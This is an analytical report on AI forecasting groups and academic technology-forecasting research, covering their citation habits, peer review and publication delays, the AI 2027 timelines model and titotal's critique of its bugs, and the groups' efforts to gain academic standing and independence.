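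*Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) reprints an Epoch AI chart and uses it to estimate how fast spending on training is growing. In the chart, training compute doubles every six months, so it grows 16-fold in two years. If chips become twice as efficient in that time, spending must grow eightfold, or almost threefold a year. The paper then extends the trend to trillion-dollar training runs by the end of the decade.

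Outside researchers have also analyzed METR's public data, including Ge and colleagues, who fitted a sigmoid to it. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) reproduces METR's chart and fits new statistical models to the results on its 228 tasks. It finds that the time people take on a task is a good guide overall to its difficulty for AI, but that the relationship has a kink between about 2 and 30 minutes.

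| Work | Year | What it cites from the other side | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Academic technology forecasting** | | | |
| Lafond | 2025 | AI Impacts' survey; works by Tetlock; nothing from Epoch AI or METR | Expert and AI forecasting methods |
| Tsai and colleagues | 2023 | Sevilla and Riedel on quantum computing | Example of a tested extrapolation |
| **AI progress and its effects** | | | |
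| Kwa and colleagues | 2025 | No performance-curve research | None |
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | 2024 | Moore's law; Sherry and Thompson on algorithms | Comparing rates of progress |
| *GATE* | 2025 | No performance-curve research | None |
| Cunningham | 2025 | Farmer and Lafond; Sherry and Thompson | Baseline for detecting AI's effects |
| **Other research using AI groups' work** | | | |
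| *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* | 2025 | Ho and colleagues; an Epoch AI web post | Earlier estimates of algorithmic progress |
| *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants* | 2025 | Epoch AI's 2022 paper on compute | Study of what drives AI progress |
| *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* | 2024 | Epoch AI's chart of training compute | Estimating growth in spending |
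| *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* | 2026 | METR's method and data | Statistical critique |

The purposes given for Lafond's references are inferred from their titles. In these ten works, the AI groups and the performance-curve researchers cite each other little, but the same isn't true of the AI groups and universities in general. Even with the performance-curve researchers, the gap isn't complete, since MIRI used both academic collections in 2014, and Besiroglu and Thompson's joint study of AI research appeared in *Research Policy*.

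### AI in the field's leading journal

In 2020, Gruetzemacher and colleagues noted the "dearth of broader AI forecasting studies" in *Technological Forecasting and Social Change*, which they called the leading academic outlet for technology forecasting. They suggested the reason might be that progress in AI is hard to measure, its applications are varied and keep changing, and even human intelligence is hard to define.

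The journal had published some work on the subject, including a 2011 survey of experts on human-level AI by Seth Baum, Ben Goertzel and Ted Goertzel. In 2017 it published Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne's study of automation, which estimated that 47% of American jobs were at high risk. Later in 2020, it published a survey by Gruetzemacher and two others that asked AI practitioners how many jobs AI might displace. The shortage was therefore mainly in forecasts of AI's capabilities.

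There is little evidence on whether the remark still holds in 2026. Lafond's 2025 chapter cites seven articles from the journal, none of them about AI. But a chapter on performance curves would probably leave out surveys of AI experts or studies of jobs, even if the journal had published dozens. A fair test would count the journal's articles on AI since 2020 and separate forecasts of AI progress from studies of how firms and consumers use AI. Without that count, the remark is reliable only as a description of 2020.

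### Why the citations are few

The simplest explanation is that AI lacks the records that performance-curve researchers use. Nagy and colleagues needed ten consecutive years of cost and production data. Epoch AI has training costs for few of the models it tracks, and the MIT price record covers less than two years. These gaps would keep AI out of the academic hindcasts.

The explanation is weaker for a general review such as Lafond's. The compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance is a kind of cost, and Ho and colleagues estimated how it changed from 2012 to 2023. They collected about 410 language models and had enough information to use 370. Their data show that AI progress had become measurable in terms close to the academics' own, though the data do not form a series with one value a year.

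There is also some evidence that the academics focus on energy. RePEc, an online index that covers mainly economics, automatically lists the works that share the most citations with Lafond's review. At least eight of the 19 works listed are about energy technologies, including solar panels and electrolysers, and none is about AI. The list could therefore miss machine learning research.

A focus on energy can't explain why the whole field neglects AI. Of the 25 studies that Tsai and colleagues reviewed, only two are specifically about energy. Six are about aircraft, and others are about tanks, skyscrapers and space travel. Researchers with such varied interests could have chosen AI, and the review probably excluded some who did, because it required a test on held-back data.

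Academics may also overlook AI results because the groups publish them as web pages. This could affect a systematic review, which starts from a database search, but it does not explain much when researchers choose their own references. Lafond cites preprints and an open letter from a website, and the MIT team cites an Epoch AI web post.

The best-supported explanation for what the AI groups cite is that they look to machine learning and economics. The long reference lists of Kwa and colleagues at METR and of *GATE* draw heavily on those fields, and METR's also draws on psychology. This describes the groups' habits but doesn't explain them. The lists don't show whether the researchers had never come across the performance-curve work or knew of it and thought it irrelevant. Either is possible, since the LessWrong forum has a page that praises the Santa Fe database.

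### What each side loses

Most directly, the AI groups miss out on evidence about forecast errors. Kwa and colleagues at METR left future changes in the trend out of their forecast range. Academic hindcasts show how far forecasts were off when past trends continued or changed, and METR could have used these errors as a starting point for including such changes.

The groups also risk repeating work. In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho and colleagues tested whether progress had switched to a faster rate at the start of any year from 2016 to 2020. Only the 2017 cutoff showed a pronounced difference, and they warned that they had too little data to detect small changes. In a 2011 paper, Nagy and colleagues could not distinguish such a switch from a steady acceleration. Citing that paper would have helped readers judge how much the later test could reveal.

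The literature that *GATE* doesn't cite is relevant to how its model works. In the model, research on hardware and software lowers the cost of effective compute, which is computing power adjusted for better algorithms. Experience-curve research is about whether making more chips also lowers their cost. If it does, a model without this effect could underestimate the growth of compute. Nordhaus argues that fitted experience curves exaggerate the effect, so a model that relied on them could overestimate that growth. A modeller who knew both arguments could run the model with and without the effect.

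For academics, AI is an unusually fast-moving case on which to test their methods. The longest AI time horizon grew about 3,300-fold between 2019 and 2025, while the price of solar panels took 57 years to fall by a factor of about 2,300. Researchers can therefore find out within a few years whether their AI forecasts were wrong.

Researchers could also use AI progress to test Farmer and Lafond's finding that technologies that improve faster also improve more erratically. The time horizon has grown faster than the cost of DNA sequencing fell. If the pattern holds at that speed, K should be large and AI forecasts should have very wide error ranges. If K is small, AI is an exception worth explaining. METR has repeatedly changed its tasks, which complicates the test because a revision to the measure can look like a shock to the technology.

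The two sides also share a theoretical connection that neither has emphasized. *Learning curves in natural and artificial systems* (2026) traces learning curves from psychology through Wright's curve for aircraft to the scaling laws of language models. It describes an engineer planning a new language model as "using Wright's curve, with tokens in place of aircraft".

The paper relates the shape of a learning curve to how often the learner meets each situation. If all situations are about equally common, errors fall exponentially with experience. If a few are common and many are rare, the learner masters the common ones early but keeps meeting unfamiliar ones, so errors fall more slowly, along a power law like Wright's. The rare situations might be unusual faults on a production line in manufacturing, or unusual words or facts in language. Researchers could use academic cost records and AI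 groups' training records to test whether the same explanation fits both.

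## Where the work is published and how errors are found

Researchers in both communities usually post a paper online before it has been formally reviewed. Many then send it to a journal or conference for peer review, in which other specialists look for mistakes and advise on whether to publish. The table follows twelve works from their first public version to a reviewed one. The oldest is the comparison of six cost formulas by Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013).

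| Work | First public version | Reviewed venue | Months between |
|---|---|---|---|
| **University research** | | | |
| Nagy and colleagues, six cost formulas | July 2012 | *PLOS ONE*, February 2013 | 7 |
| Farmer and Lafond, random walk | February 2015 | *Research Policy*, April 2016 | 14 |
| Lafond and colleagues, experience curves | March 2017 | *Technological Forecasting and Social Change*, March 2018 | 12 |
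| Gruetzemacher and colleagues, Delphi study | August 2020 | *Technological Forecasting and Social Change*, September 2021 | 13 |
| **Joint work** | | | |
| Besiroglu and colleagues, deep learning in research | December 2022 | *Research Policy*, September 2024 | 21 |
| **AI forecasting groups** | | | |
| Grace and colleagues, first survey of AI researchers | May 2017 | *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research*, July 2018 | 14 |
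| AI Impacts, discontinuities | Web pages, 2015 to 2020 | None known | |
| Epoch AI, training compute | February 2022 | International Joint Conference on Neural Networks, July 2022 | 5 |
| Ho and colleagues, algorithmic progress | March 2024 | NeurIPS, December 2024 | 9 |
| Kwa and colleagues, time horizons | March 2025 | NeurIPS, December 2025 | 9 |
| Epoch AI, *GATE* | March 2025 | None known | |
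| AI Futures Project, *AI 2027* timelines model | April 2025 | None known | |

The last column gives the wait until the date of the journal issue or conference. Journals often put accepted papers online before the issue comes out, so some of the actual waits were shorter.

The academics post preprints as readily as the AI groups do, and they also revise them. The current online version of Farmer and Lafond's paper was posted nine months after the first version, and the current version of the experience-curve paper six months after its first, but it is unclear from the dates whether reviewers prompted the changes. In their Delphi paper, Gruetzemacher and colleagues regretted how few AI forecasting studies *Technological Forecasting and Social Change* had published. The journal later published the paper.

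The median wait for publication was 12 months for the nine reviewed works. The three conference papers took 5 to 9 months, and the journal articles took 7 to 21. A year's delay is a bigger problem for AI forecasters than for people who study solar panels. Solar panel prices fall by about 10% in an average year, while AI time horizons more than triple, even at METR's original doubling time of 207 days.

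Most of the AI groups' peer-reviewed papers appeared at machine learning conferences. Reviewers there know how developers train and test AI models, but few are likely to know the research on performance curves. This may be one reason no reviewer got Kwa and colleagues to compare their fitted line with a random walk.

### The *AI 2027* timelines model

The AI Futures Project published *AI 2027* in April 2025 as a story with five technical appendices. One appendix, mainly by Eli Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic, forecast when a "superhuman coder" would arrive, meaning an AI system that can do any coding task the best engineer at the leading AI company can do, but much faster and more cheaply.

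The simpler of its two methods extended METR's trend, starting from a time horizon of 15 minutes at an 80% success rate and a doubling time of 4.5 months. Lifland assumed that a superhuman coder would need a time horizon of ten years, and Jurkovic assumed six weeks. The program ran many times with random values for the uncertain inputs, which gave a range of arrival dates.

In about 45% of the runs, growth was superexponential, meaning faster than exponential, because each doubling took 10% less time than the one before. The time needed for n doublings is then the sum of a geometric series:

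4.5 × (1 − 0.9^n) / (1 − 0.9) = 45 × (1 − 0.9^n) months

Ten years of work is about 20,000 hours, roughly 16 doublings from 15 minutes. These doublings would take 73 months with a constant doubling time, or 37 months with shrinking doubling times. The model then reduced both figures, on the assumption that better AI speeds up AI research.

Lifland's median for a superhuman coder was August 2027 with this method and December 2028 with the second, more complicated one. FutureSearch, a forecasting company that supplied its own inputs, got a median of 2032. Lifland's overall estimate, after allowing for what the models left out, was 2030, and Kokotajlo's was 2028. In the story, the superhuman coder arrives in March 2027. The project later explained that 2027 had been its most likely year and that its medians were somewhat later.

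### titotal's critique

In June 2025 the forum writer titotal, a computational physicist who also spotted the Forecasting Research Institute's misreported result, published a long critique of this appendix. They ran the code, redrew its curves and asked Lifland to check a draft for factual errors.

titotal mainly criticized the superexponential curve. Each doubling on it takes 10% less time than the last, so the time horizon becomes infinite after 45 months, wherever it starts. If AI models could manage only tasks of 15 nanoseconds, the formula would add about 36 doublings before they reached ten-year tasks, but only eight months. titotal thought such an odd curve needed strong evidence and found almost none.

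*Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, which the AI Futures Project wrote in late 2025, argued that if the starting horizon is much shorter, the first doubling time should be longer, because doublings get easier as AI gets more capable. This is a reasonable defence against the nanosecond example. But the date when the horizon becomes infinite still depends entirely on the first doubling time and the 10% speed-up, and the original simulation treated the 10% as certain. At 8%, the horizon becomes infinite after 56 months instead of 45.

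titotal's second point was that METR's data could not support so elaborate a model. They fitted two superexponential curves, each with three adjustable numbers, to METR's 11 data points. The curves were almost identical over the past, but by 2030 one gave an infinite time horizon and the other a few months. Nagy and colleagues had met the same problem with a century of data on information technology. The *AI 2027* model had at least nine adjustable numbers in its simpler form and about fourteen in the other.

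They also ran the model backwards. It multiplied the speed of AI research by a factor that rose from about 1.1 in 2025 to 8.5 (in Lifland's version) when the superhuman coder arrived. When they extended the model back to 2022 with Jurkovic's numbers, the factor fell to about 0.6. Taken literally, that would mean AI tools slowed research down in 2022, but Jurkovic himself had estimated that the tools made algorithmic progress 3% to 30% faster.

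The second method began with RE-Bench, a set of machine learning research tasks made by METR. The appendix described an S-curve fitted to AI scores on these tasks, with a ceiling well above the best human score. titotal found that the program never used this curve. Instead, it used a date range that each forecaster had entered for when AI would match the best human. Lifland's range ran to January 2031, although the fitted curve put the date between early 2026 and early 2027.

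titotal made a mistake here too. They first accused the appendix of leaving out those date ranges, then withdrew the charge when the project pointed to the table that contained them.

The best-known graph from *AI 2027* did not come from the model. It showed each doubling getting 15% easier instead of the model's 10%. Kokotajlo and Scott Alexander, who helped write the story, had compared METR's newer results with this graph and presented them as support for the forecast.

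### The reply and the rebuilt model

The project quickly acknowledged some of the faults and paid titotal $500 under its scheme for rewarding useful criticism. It paid another critic, Peter Johnson, the same amount. Its full reply came about half a year later.

A bug caused the low figure for 2022. Lifland had meant to interpolate only the part of the speed-up factor above 1, from 0.1 to 7.5, but the program interpolated the whole factor, from 1.1 to 8.5. Halfway to the superhuman coder, geometric interpolation gives a factor of 3.06 with the bug and 1.87 without it, so AI sped up research much too early in the model. Correcting this bug alone delayed Lifland's median by nine months.

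After the bug was fixed, the superexponential curve, which titotal disliked most, fitted the older METR results much better, and the exponential curve fitted them worse. The AI Futures Project called the good fit largely luck, because nobody had run the model backwards before publication. It said that doing so would have exposed the bug.

The project corrected everything titotal and Johnson had found, along with a few smaller problems it found itself. These corrections moved Lifland's median date for a superhuman coder from August 2027 to November 2029, and lowered the chance of one by the end of 2027 from about 55% to about 30%. Some of the change came before the critique, in an updated model with later dates that Lifland posted in early June.

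The project kept the superexponential curve and now thinks it should have given it more than 45% of the weight. Its main argument builds on Kwa and colleagues' point that an AI able to do tasks of any length would have an infinite time horizon. If developers ever build such an AI, growth in time horizons must at some point become faster than exponential.

This is sound, but it doesn't say when the acceleration begins. Time horizons could grow exponentially until just before such an AI arrived, which the project accepts as possible but considers unlikely. Lifland drew on his own programming experience to compare the step from one-hour to four-hour tasks with the step from one week to four weeks, and that step with the one from one year to four years. He concluded that the curve accelerates too much at short lengths and too little at long ones. He called this weak evidence, though there was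 little other evidence available. The question was still open in August 2026, when AXRP's podcast episode *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) listed "When do time horizons go infinite?" among its topics.

While preparing its reply, the project found another bug in the famous graph. The program had shortened the doublings of the logarithm of the time horizon instead of the time horizon itself, so the curve rose too fast in 2025. titotal had noticed that the graph's early doublings shortened by far more than 15%, but had not traced this to a bug.

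On 30 December 2025 the project replaced the model with the one in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025). The new model still uses METR's trend to estimate how capable AI must be to take over coding. It then models the effects on research, taking into account compute supply, staff numbers, and how well AI chooses experiments.

With Lifland's inputs, the median date for a superhuman coder moved about five years later, to 2032. Running both models once with their median inputs gave a similar gap, from January 2027 to December 2031. The project attributes about two years of the gap to a smaller effect of AI on research before the superhuman coder arrives. It attributes about one year each to new estimates of the time horizon trend and other inputs, slower growth in compute and staff, and the compute that experiments need.

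Part of the two years comes from the bug, and another part from a mistake that titotal's critique did not mention. The old model assumed that if AI permanently doubled the speed of research, the efficiency of AI software would also grow twice as fast permanently. In the economists' production function for ideas, a single lasting doubling of research effort raises growth only temporarily. The new model uses an equation of this kind, as Epoch AI's *GATE* did before *AI 2027* came out.

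The rebuilt model also had problems. On 8 January 2026 the project corrected its published comparison, and the correction moved the new dates slightly later. One early reader complained that the equations were scattered through drop-down menus. After talking to the developers at their office for an hour, the reader posted all of the equations in a comment.

Lifland's overall median for an automated coder was mid-2032, with an 80% range from 2027 to 2085. Kokotajlo's median was 2030. An automated coder is an AI that could replace an AI company's whole coding staff.

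A model with faults can still make an accurate forecast. For September 2026, 17 months after publication, the original superexponential curve gives an 80% time horizon of about 6 hours and the exponential curve gives about 3.5 hours, both without any speed-up of AI research. GPT-6 Astra's reported time horizon is a working week at a 50% success rate. In METR's early data, 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, which would put Astra's 80% horizon at 7 to 10 hours. This comparison is rough, but progress so far has been closer to the superexponential curve.

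### Would a journal have caught the faults?

Tyler Cowen, an economist who had commented on *GATE*, quoted titotal's list of faults in the Marginal Revolution post *Modeling errors in AI doom circles* (2025). He had argued for years that warnings about AI doom need traditional peer review and formal modelling, and he thought this episode proved him right.

The case does not support the second demand, because *AI 2027* already had a formal model. titotal was able to find the faults because the project had published its code. The demand for peer review is more plausible. From the write-up alone, a reviewer could have seen that there were almost no equations, that one curve ran to infinity, and that nobody had tested the model on past data. A reviewer applying the same standard as Tsai and colleagues would have asked for such a test, which by the project's own account would have exposed the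 bug. A growth economist might also have noticed that the model left out diminishing returns.

Other faults were harder to see. Reviewers usually read a paper without running its code, and even someone who ran this code could miss a lot. *The practical value of flawed models* was written by someone who had tried the simulation before titotal's critique came out. They distrusted the superexponential curve enough to set its probability to about zero, but they did not notice how strange the curve was or find several other problems that titotal identified. METR's time horizons paper went through conference review, but in March 2026 METR found a mistake in its curve fitting.

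*AI 2027* also had informal reviewers. The project said that hundreds of people, including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, had read the text before publication. It is unknown how many examined the model, and the project chose its own readers. A journal editor would have chosen reviewers the authors did not know and asked them to examine the method.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes as thezvi, answered Cowen in *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts*. He considered titotal's post peer review, because a knowledgeable stranger had criticized a published model in detail and its authors had then changed it. He called traditional review "completely broken" for work like this. He accepted some of titotal's technical points and agreed that the model, like most AI forecasts, expressed too little uncertainty, but he noted that more uncertainty makes early dates more likely as well as late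 ones.

The case supports his point about speed. titotal published about two months after *AI 2027*, whereas the fastest reviewed work in the table took five months and the median took a year. If the April 2025 model had taken 14 months, as Farmer and Lafond's paper did, it would have appeared in a journal in June 2026, five months after its authors had replaced it. Reviewers would have sent their comments sooner, but the public would not normally have seen them.

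Correcting the model took much longer than criticising it. The project replaced it about nine months after publication, which is as long as Ho and colleagues and Kwa and colleagues waited for their conferences. Almost a million people visited the website in the first few weeks, and a video about the story later had millions of views. Review before publication could have changed what those people read.

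The blogger dynomight (2025) criticized journal review more broadly in *Thoughts on the AI 2027 discourse*. dynomight argued that authors write obscurely to please reviewers and hide weaknesses, that reviewers are unpaid and hurried, and that authors often ignore readers' questions. Journals, dynomight added, rarely withdraw a paper when someone later finds an error. dynomight guessed that reviewed papers contain 10 to 100 times as many mistakes as people generally think, but gave no data to support this.

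One complaint about peer review is that reviewers usually come from the authors' own field and tend to share its habits and blind spots. A machine learning conference might well have accepted a model that had not been tested on past data and did not account for diminishing returns. A journal of technology forecasting or economics would have been more likely to object, so the complaint supports choosing a different venue rather than avoiding review.

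dynomight's alternative was the kind of exchange that followed *AI 2027*, in which someone posts a model quickly, a critic finds faults, the author accepts some and disputes others, and more people join in. A reader replied that machine learning already works much like this and does worse than the rest of computer science, because detailed public criticism goes almost entirely to famous papers. Journal review makes someone read the obscure ones.

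titotal's own account supports that reader. They had planned to ignore *AI 2027* and wait for its predictions to fail, and changed their mind only because it kept spreading. Even then they examined one of the five appendices. thezvi accepted that attention decides which work gets a careful reading and advised authors who want review to earn it with views. That is little help to a group like AI Impacts, whose investigation of technological jumps covered 38 trends and has no known reviewed version.

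Another commenter, replying to Mowshowitz, pointed out that when authors answer a criticism, an editor decides whether the answer is good enough, which no public debate can do. The *AI 2027* authors decided that for themselves, without needing anyone independent to approve the result. They fixed the bugs and improved the explanations, but became more confident about the disputed curve. The commenter added that few readers of the original were likely to read the critique, and that most lacked the time or expertise to check the method themselves.

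The commenter saw no need to choose between public criticism and journal review, since public criticism can continue after a journal accepts a paper, and many journals now publish the reviewers' reports. Nine of the twelve works in the table combined open posting with review. The AI Futures Project could have done the same by posting its model in April 2025, correcting it in response to public criticism over the summer, and then submitting it to a journal.

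## How the AI groups have sought academic standing

The AI groups have sought academic credibility by publishing in journals, working with university laboratories, recruiting professors and letting outside experts review their papers. Official and academic reports also use their data.

### University partners and founders

Epoch AI's closest university partner has been Neil Thompson's group, MIT FutureTech, where Epoch co-founder Tamay Besiroglu also worked. The partnership's biggest success by academic standards was a study by Besiroglu and colleagues on the use of deep learning in research, which *Research Policy* published in 2024. Thompson was the corresponding author, the person responsible to the journal for the paper.

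Another paper carried MIT's name only as an affiliation. In *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) asked whether AI could speed up economic growth about tenfold. A richer economy can build more machines but can't quickly add workers, which slows growth. If it could also buy AI workers, extra output would pay for more of them, and they would produce still more. They weighed nine objections, including regulation and production bottlenecks, and concluded that such growth was plausible but that nobody should be highly confident of it.

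The paper lists Besiroglu under both Epoch AI and MIT FutureTech. Universities do not normally check a preprint before a researcher lists them as an affiliation, though some readers may take the MIT name as a sign of approval. The two organisations are partners but do not always agree. Gundlach and colleagues at MIT FutureTech used Epoch AI's test scores and found that the price of a given level of AI performance fell more slowly than Epoch AI had estimated.

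The AI Futures Project has a smaller link with Georgetown University. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop about automating AI research, held by the university's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, is named on the report. It came out in January 2026, a few weeks after the project had replaced its faulty timelines model. The report records what the workshop participants thought, so it does not endorse the project's forecasts.

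The Forecasting Research Institute included academics from the start. Philip Tetlock, its chief scientist, is a professor at the University of Pennsylvania. In March 2022, he and two colleagues, one of them an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, proposed scoring forecasts about the distant future by testing how well people predict other forecasters' judgments (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, 2022).

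A forecaster might put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 2% and expect the median answer from a group of experts to be 5%. Nobody can score the first number for decades, but the organisers can score the second as soon as the experts reply. The institute used this idea in its tournament, which began three months later. A good score shows that a forecaster understands what the others think. It doesn't show that the group is right, because its members could all make the same mistake and still predict each other perfectly.

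Tetlock's reputation rests mainly on his work on forecasts of political questions that were settled within months or a few years. That work is weaker support for forecasts about 2100. The institute's superforecasters also underestimated AI's progress in mathematics.

### Reviews commissioned by Open Philanthropy

Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) has written long reports on AI and commissioned outside experts to review them. Its researcher Tom Davidson wrote *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth* in 2021, two years before Erdil and Besiroglu took up the same question. The report found no good economic reason to rule out transformative AI this century. Open Philanthropy published the reviewers' comments, which most journals keep private, so readers could see more of the disagreement than readers of a typical article.

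However, these reviewers could not reject a report. In another 2021 report for Open Philanthropy, Joe Carlsmith estimated a roughly 5% chance that power-seeking AI systems would cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. About a dozen reviewers gave their own estimates, which ranged from less than 0.001% to more than 75%.

The reviewers' backgrounds help to explain the range. One of the academic philosophers gave the lowest estimate, and people who worked on AI safety gave the highest. Daniel Kokotajlo, who now runs the AI Futures Project, was one of the AI safety reviewers. Open Philanthropy chose the reviewers, and a different mix would have moved the average a long way. It would be unfair to say that the report passed review, but the reviews are still useful because they show which steps of the argument people disputed.

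### The Unjournal's ratings

The Unjournal pays experts to evaluate papers in public, mostly in economics and social science, but does not accept or reject them. Each evaluator writes a critique and scores the paper from 0 to 100 on seven criteria, with a 90% interval for each score (Klotzbücher, Reinstein and colleagues, *Just Ask the Model*, 2026). Evaluators also rate the level of journal the paper deserves, on a scale where 5 is the highest, and predict the level of journal that will publish it.

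The Forecasting Research Institute is the only one of the five AI groups whose work The Unjournal is known to have evaluated. As of July 2026, The Unjournal's list of its latest evaluations includes nothing by Epoch AI, METR, AI Impacts or the AI Futures Project. Cost is unlikely to be the reason, since evaluating a paper costs about $1,700, according to The Unjournal's funding proposal *Benchmarking AI Research Evaluation*.

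In July and August 2024, two anonymous evaluators assessed the institute's working paper on its tournament. A public index of economics papers lists their evaluations but gives no scores. The best available account of their criticisms is *Deep Analysis*, an unverified comparison that Anthropic's Claude wrote at The Unjournal's request. According to Claude, the evaluators thought the paper's intervals did not capture the uncertainty properly. They also asked whether the dropout of about a third of the participants had biased the results.

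The institute's researchers did not reply in writing, but in 2025 they published a revised version in the *International Journal of Forecasting*. Claude found that the revision reflected only three of the evaluators' ten suggestions, and thought the journal's reviewers were more likely to have prompted those changes. One of the three was a comparison with the Delphi method, which the 2023 version did not mention.

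The tournament was much like a Delphi study in that participants first made forecasts alone and then discussed them. But they could see each other's forecasts early and were not always anonymous. The revised paper says that anonymity might have made it easier for people to change their minds. If Claude's account is right, publishing in a forecasting journal led to this comparison with an older method, which the first version had ignored.

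The Unjournal has also rated three papers by other researchers on related subjects. *Exceptional Research from The Unjournal* (Reinstein, 2025), an analysis prepared with AI help, gives the journal levels below. The average deserved level across 45 papers was 3.84.

| Paper | Written by | Evaluated | Level deserved | Level expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* | Three university economists | 2023 | 4.5 | 3.5 |
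| *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risks* | Matt Clancy of Open Philanthropy | 2024 | 4.5 | 2.0 |
| *Towards Best Practices in AGI Safety and Governance* | Researchers at GovAI | 2025 | 4.0 | 3.5 |

The first paper also received overall scores of 80 out of 100 from Benzell, in *Evaluation 1 of 'Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth'* (2023), and 92 from Trammell, in *Evaluation 2 of 'Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth'* (2023). The average across the 45 papers was 75.5.

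Clancy's paper used forecasts from the institute's tournament. The paper's evaluators were not convinced that he should have preferred the superforecasters' estimates to the domain experts'.

The evaluators expected all three papers to appear in lower-ranked journals than they deserved. They could be right that journals undervalue work on AI and technological risk, which would make the AI groups' short list of journal articles weaker evidence against the quality of their work. But only one person rated each of the last two papers in the table, and The Unjournal selects subjects it considers global priorities.

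The ratings are also noisy. Klotzbücher and colleagues compared pairs of human evaluators who had scored the same papers. The rank correlation between their scores was 0.43, with an interval from 0.13 to 0.66, where 1 means the two put the papers in the same order and 0 means their orders were unrelated. Their scores differed by 11 points on average. A rating of 4.0 is therefore practically the same as the average of 3.84. The Unjournal's staff accept that their evaluators' judgments are not "ground truth" about quality.

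### Use in official and academic reports

The groups have gained more recognition from other organisations using their data than from any review. For example, the 2026 *International AI Safety Report* uses METR's time horizons and Epoch AI's data to describe trends in AI. The report, which Yoshua Bengio chairs, summarises research on advanced AI for governments. About a hundred experts contributed to the 2026 edition, published in February.

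Stanford University's *AI Index*, a yearly collection of statistics, draws on Epoch AI's records of notable models. For the 2024 edition, the two organisations jointly estimated training costs, including about $78 million for GPT-4. Our World in Data, a website that publishes charts on global problems, uses Epoch AI's data on training compute. It also hosts the cost records that Farmer and Lafond used in their academic research on technology forecasting.

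When a report uses a group's data, its editors evidently consider the data relevant and better than the alternatives, though for many questions about AI there are hardly any. They may not have rechecked the estimates. For example, the GPT-4 cost estimate in the *AI Index* depends on the same kind of second-hand information as Epoch AI's speculative compute figure, and publication in a university's report does not make that information more reliable.

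METR's curve-fitting mistake is another example. METR reported it a month after the safety report came out, and none of the report's many contributors had pointed it out.

Repeated use can also make one estimate look like several. If the *AI Index*, Our World in Data and the safety report give the same growth rate for training compute, all three may have taken it from Epoch AI. An error in Epoch AI's database would then appear in all three, so their agreement would not be evidence that the rate is correct.

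### Doubts about independence

Many of the people who fund, review and cite this research know one another. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which has supported three of the AI groups, also funds The Unjournal. The Unjournal addressed its funding proposal to Coefficient Giving, Epoch AI's main funder. In *Evaluation Summary and Metrics*, Pacchiardi and Reinstein (2025) disclosed a minor conflict of interest in one of the evaluations of the GovAI paper. Besiroglu and colleagues thanked Trammell for comments on their study of AI research, and he later evaluated the economists' paper on AI and growth.

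None of this is improper, and reviewers in any small field know the people they review, but it makes agreement less informative. In his report, Davidson defends a set of probabilities for the arrival of transformative AI by noting that they fit expert surveys and plausible starting assumptions. He cites the 2017 paper by Katja Grace of AI Impacts, which Open Philanthropy has funded, for the surveys and an earlier report of his own for the assumptions. Most of the researchers Grace surveyed were outsiders, so the survey was real evidence. A reader would still need to follow the citations to learn how much of the support came from the same network.

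Academic forecasters also frequently cite their own work. About 20% of the works cited in Lafond's review are by him or Farmer, while about 13% of those cited in *GATE* are by Epoch AI or its staff. This comparison is rough, but it doesn't suggest that the AI groups cite themselves unusually often. Epoch AI stands out more for its dependence on one large funder.

Shazeda Ahmed and four co-authors made the broadest criticism in "Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety", published in the journal *First Monday* in 2024. They argue that effective altruism, the study of existential risk and related movements have merged into one AI safety community, whose recruitment and research reinforce each other. They examined the community's web forums and career advice, AI forecasting, safety research and prize competitions. Someone might join through a forum, find a job through the community's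 career advice, and write forecasts that persuade others to join.

This account explains how a community could become confident in a forecast without much outside evidence, but it does not show that any particular forecast is wrong. A shared belief that AI is dangerous would not by itself change how many hours a programmer needs for one of METR's test tasks, though it could influence which tasks METR chooses and which trends people consider worth measuring.

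The Forecasting Research Institute's results are evidence against a strong version of the criticism, that shared funding determines the answers. The institute's superforecasters considered transformative AI very unlikely even by 2070, while the community thinks it is probably near. Its chief executive says he has been surprised by how few experts predict effects as large as those that AI safety researchers and company leaders discuss.

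Money from AI companies raises a separate problem. In late 2024 Epoch AI released FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems for testing AI models. OpenAI had paid for the work and had access to most of the problems, but Epoch AI disclosed this only after OpenAI had announced a record score. Some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known of OpenAI's involvement. Besiroglu admitted that Epoch AI should have been more open. He said OpenAI had agreed not to train its models on the problems, but outsiders could not verify this.

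### Trends, credentials and the case for measurement

*Empiricists vs. Extrapolators* (2026), an essay from the Foundation for American Innovation, a policy institute, defended METR's trend line against academic criticism. It calls the habit of underestimating AI progress "exponential blindness". Its main example is the preprint by Ge and colleagues, which fits an S-curve to METR's data. OpenAI and Anthropic released new models the day the preprint came out, and the essay claims that these effectively debunked it.

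METR's measurement of Claude Opus 4.6 confirmed the essay's claim about the S-curve. But a product launch cannot confirm or refute a trend until someone has tested the model, and one successful forecast does not show how long the trend will last. The essay also compares people who doubt AI's impact to people who ignore official tsunami forecasts. Agencies can check tsunami warnings within hours and have done so many times, while METR's trend has a much shorter record.

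The title's two camps also do not separate academics from outsiders, because Farmer and Lafond extrapolate too, as did Ge and colleagues, who used a different curve from METR's. In this dispute, METR's paper had passed conference review, while Ge and colleagues had an unreviewed preprint.

The Forecasting Research Institute's chief executive made a different case for its work in a forum debate about whether forecasting deserves its funding. He argues that critics should compare the institute with think tanks or with organisations that provide public measurements, such as Our World in Data and Epoch AI. Governments will probably spend billions of dollars responding to AI's economic effects, and economists will have a large say in how. If someone records now what economists, AI researchers and skilled forecasters expect, policymakers can later see which group was right.

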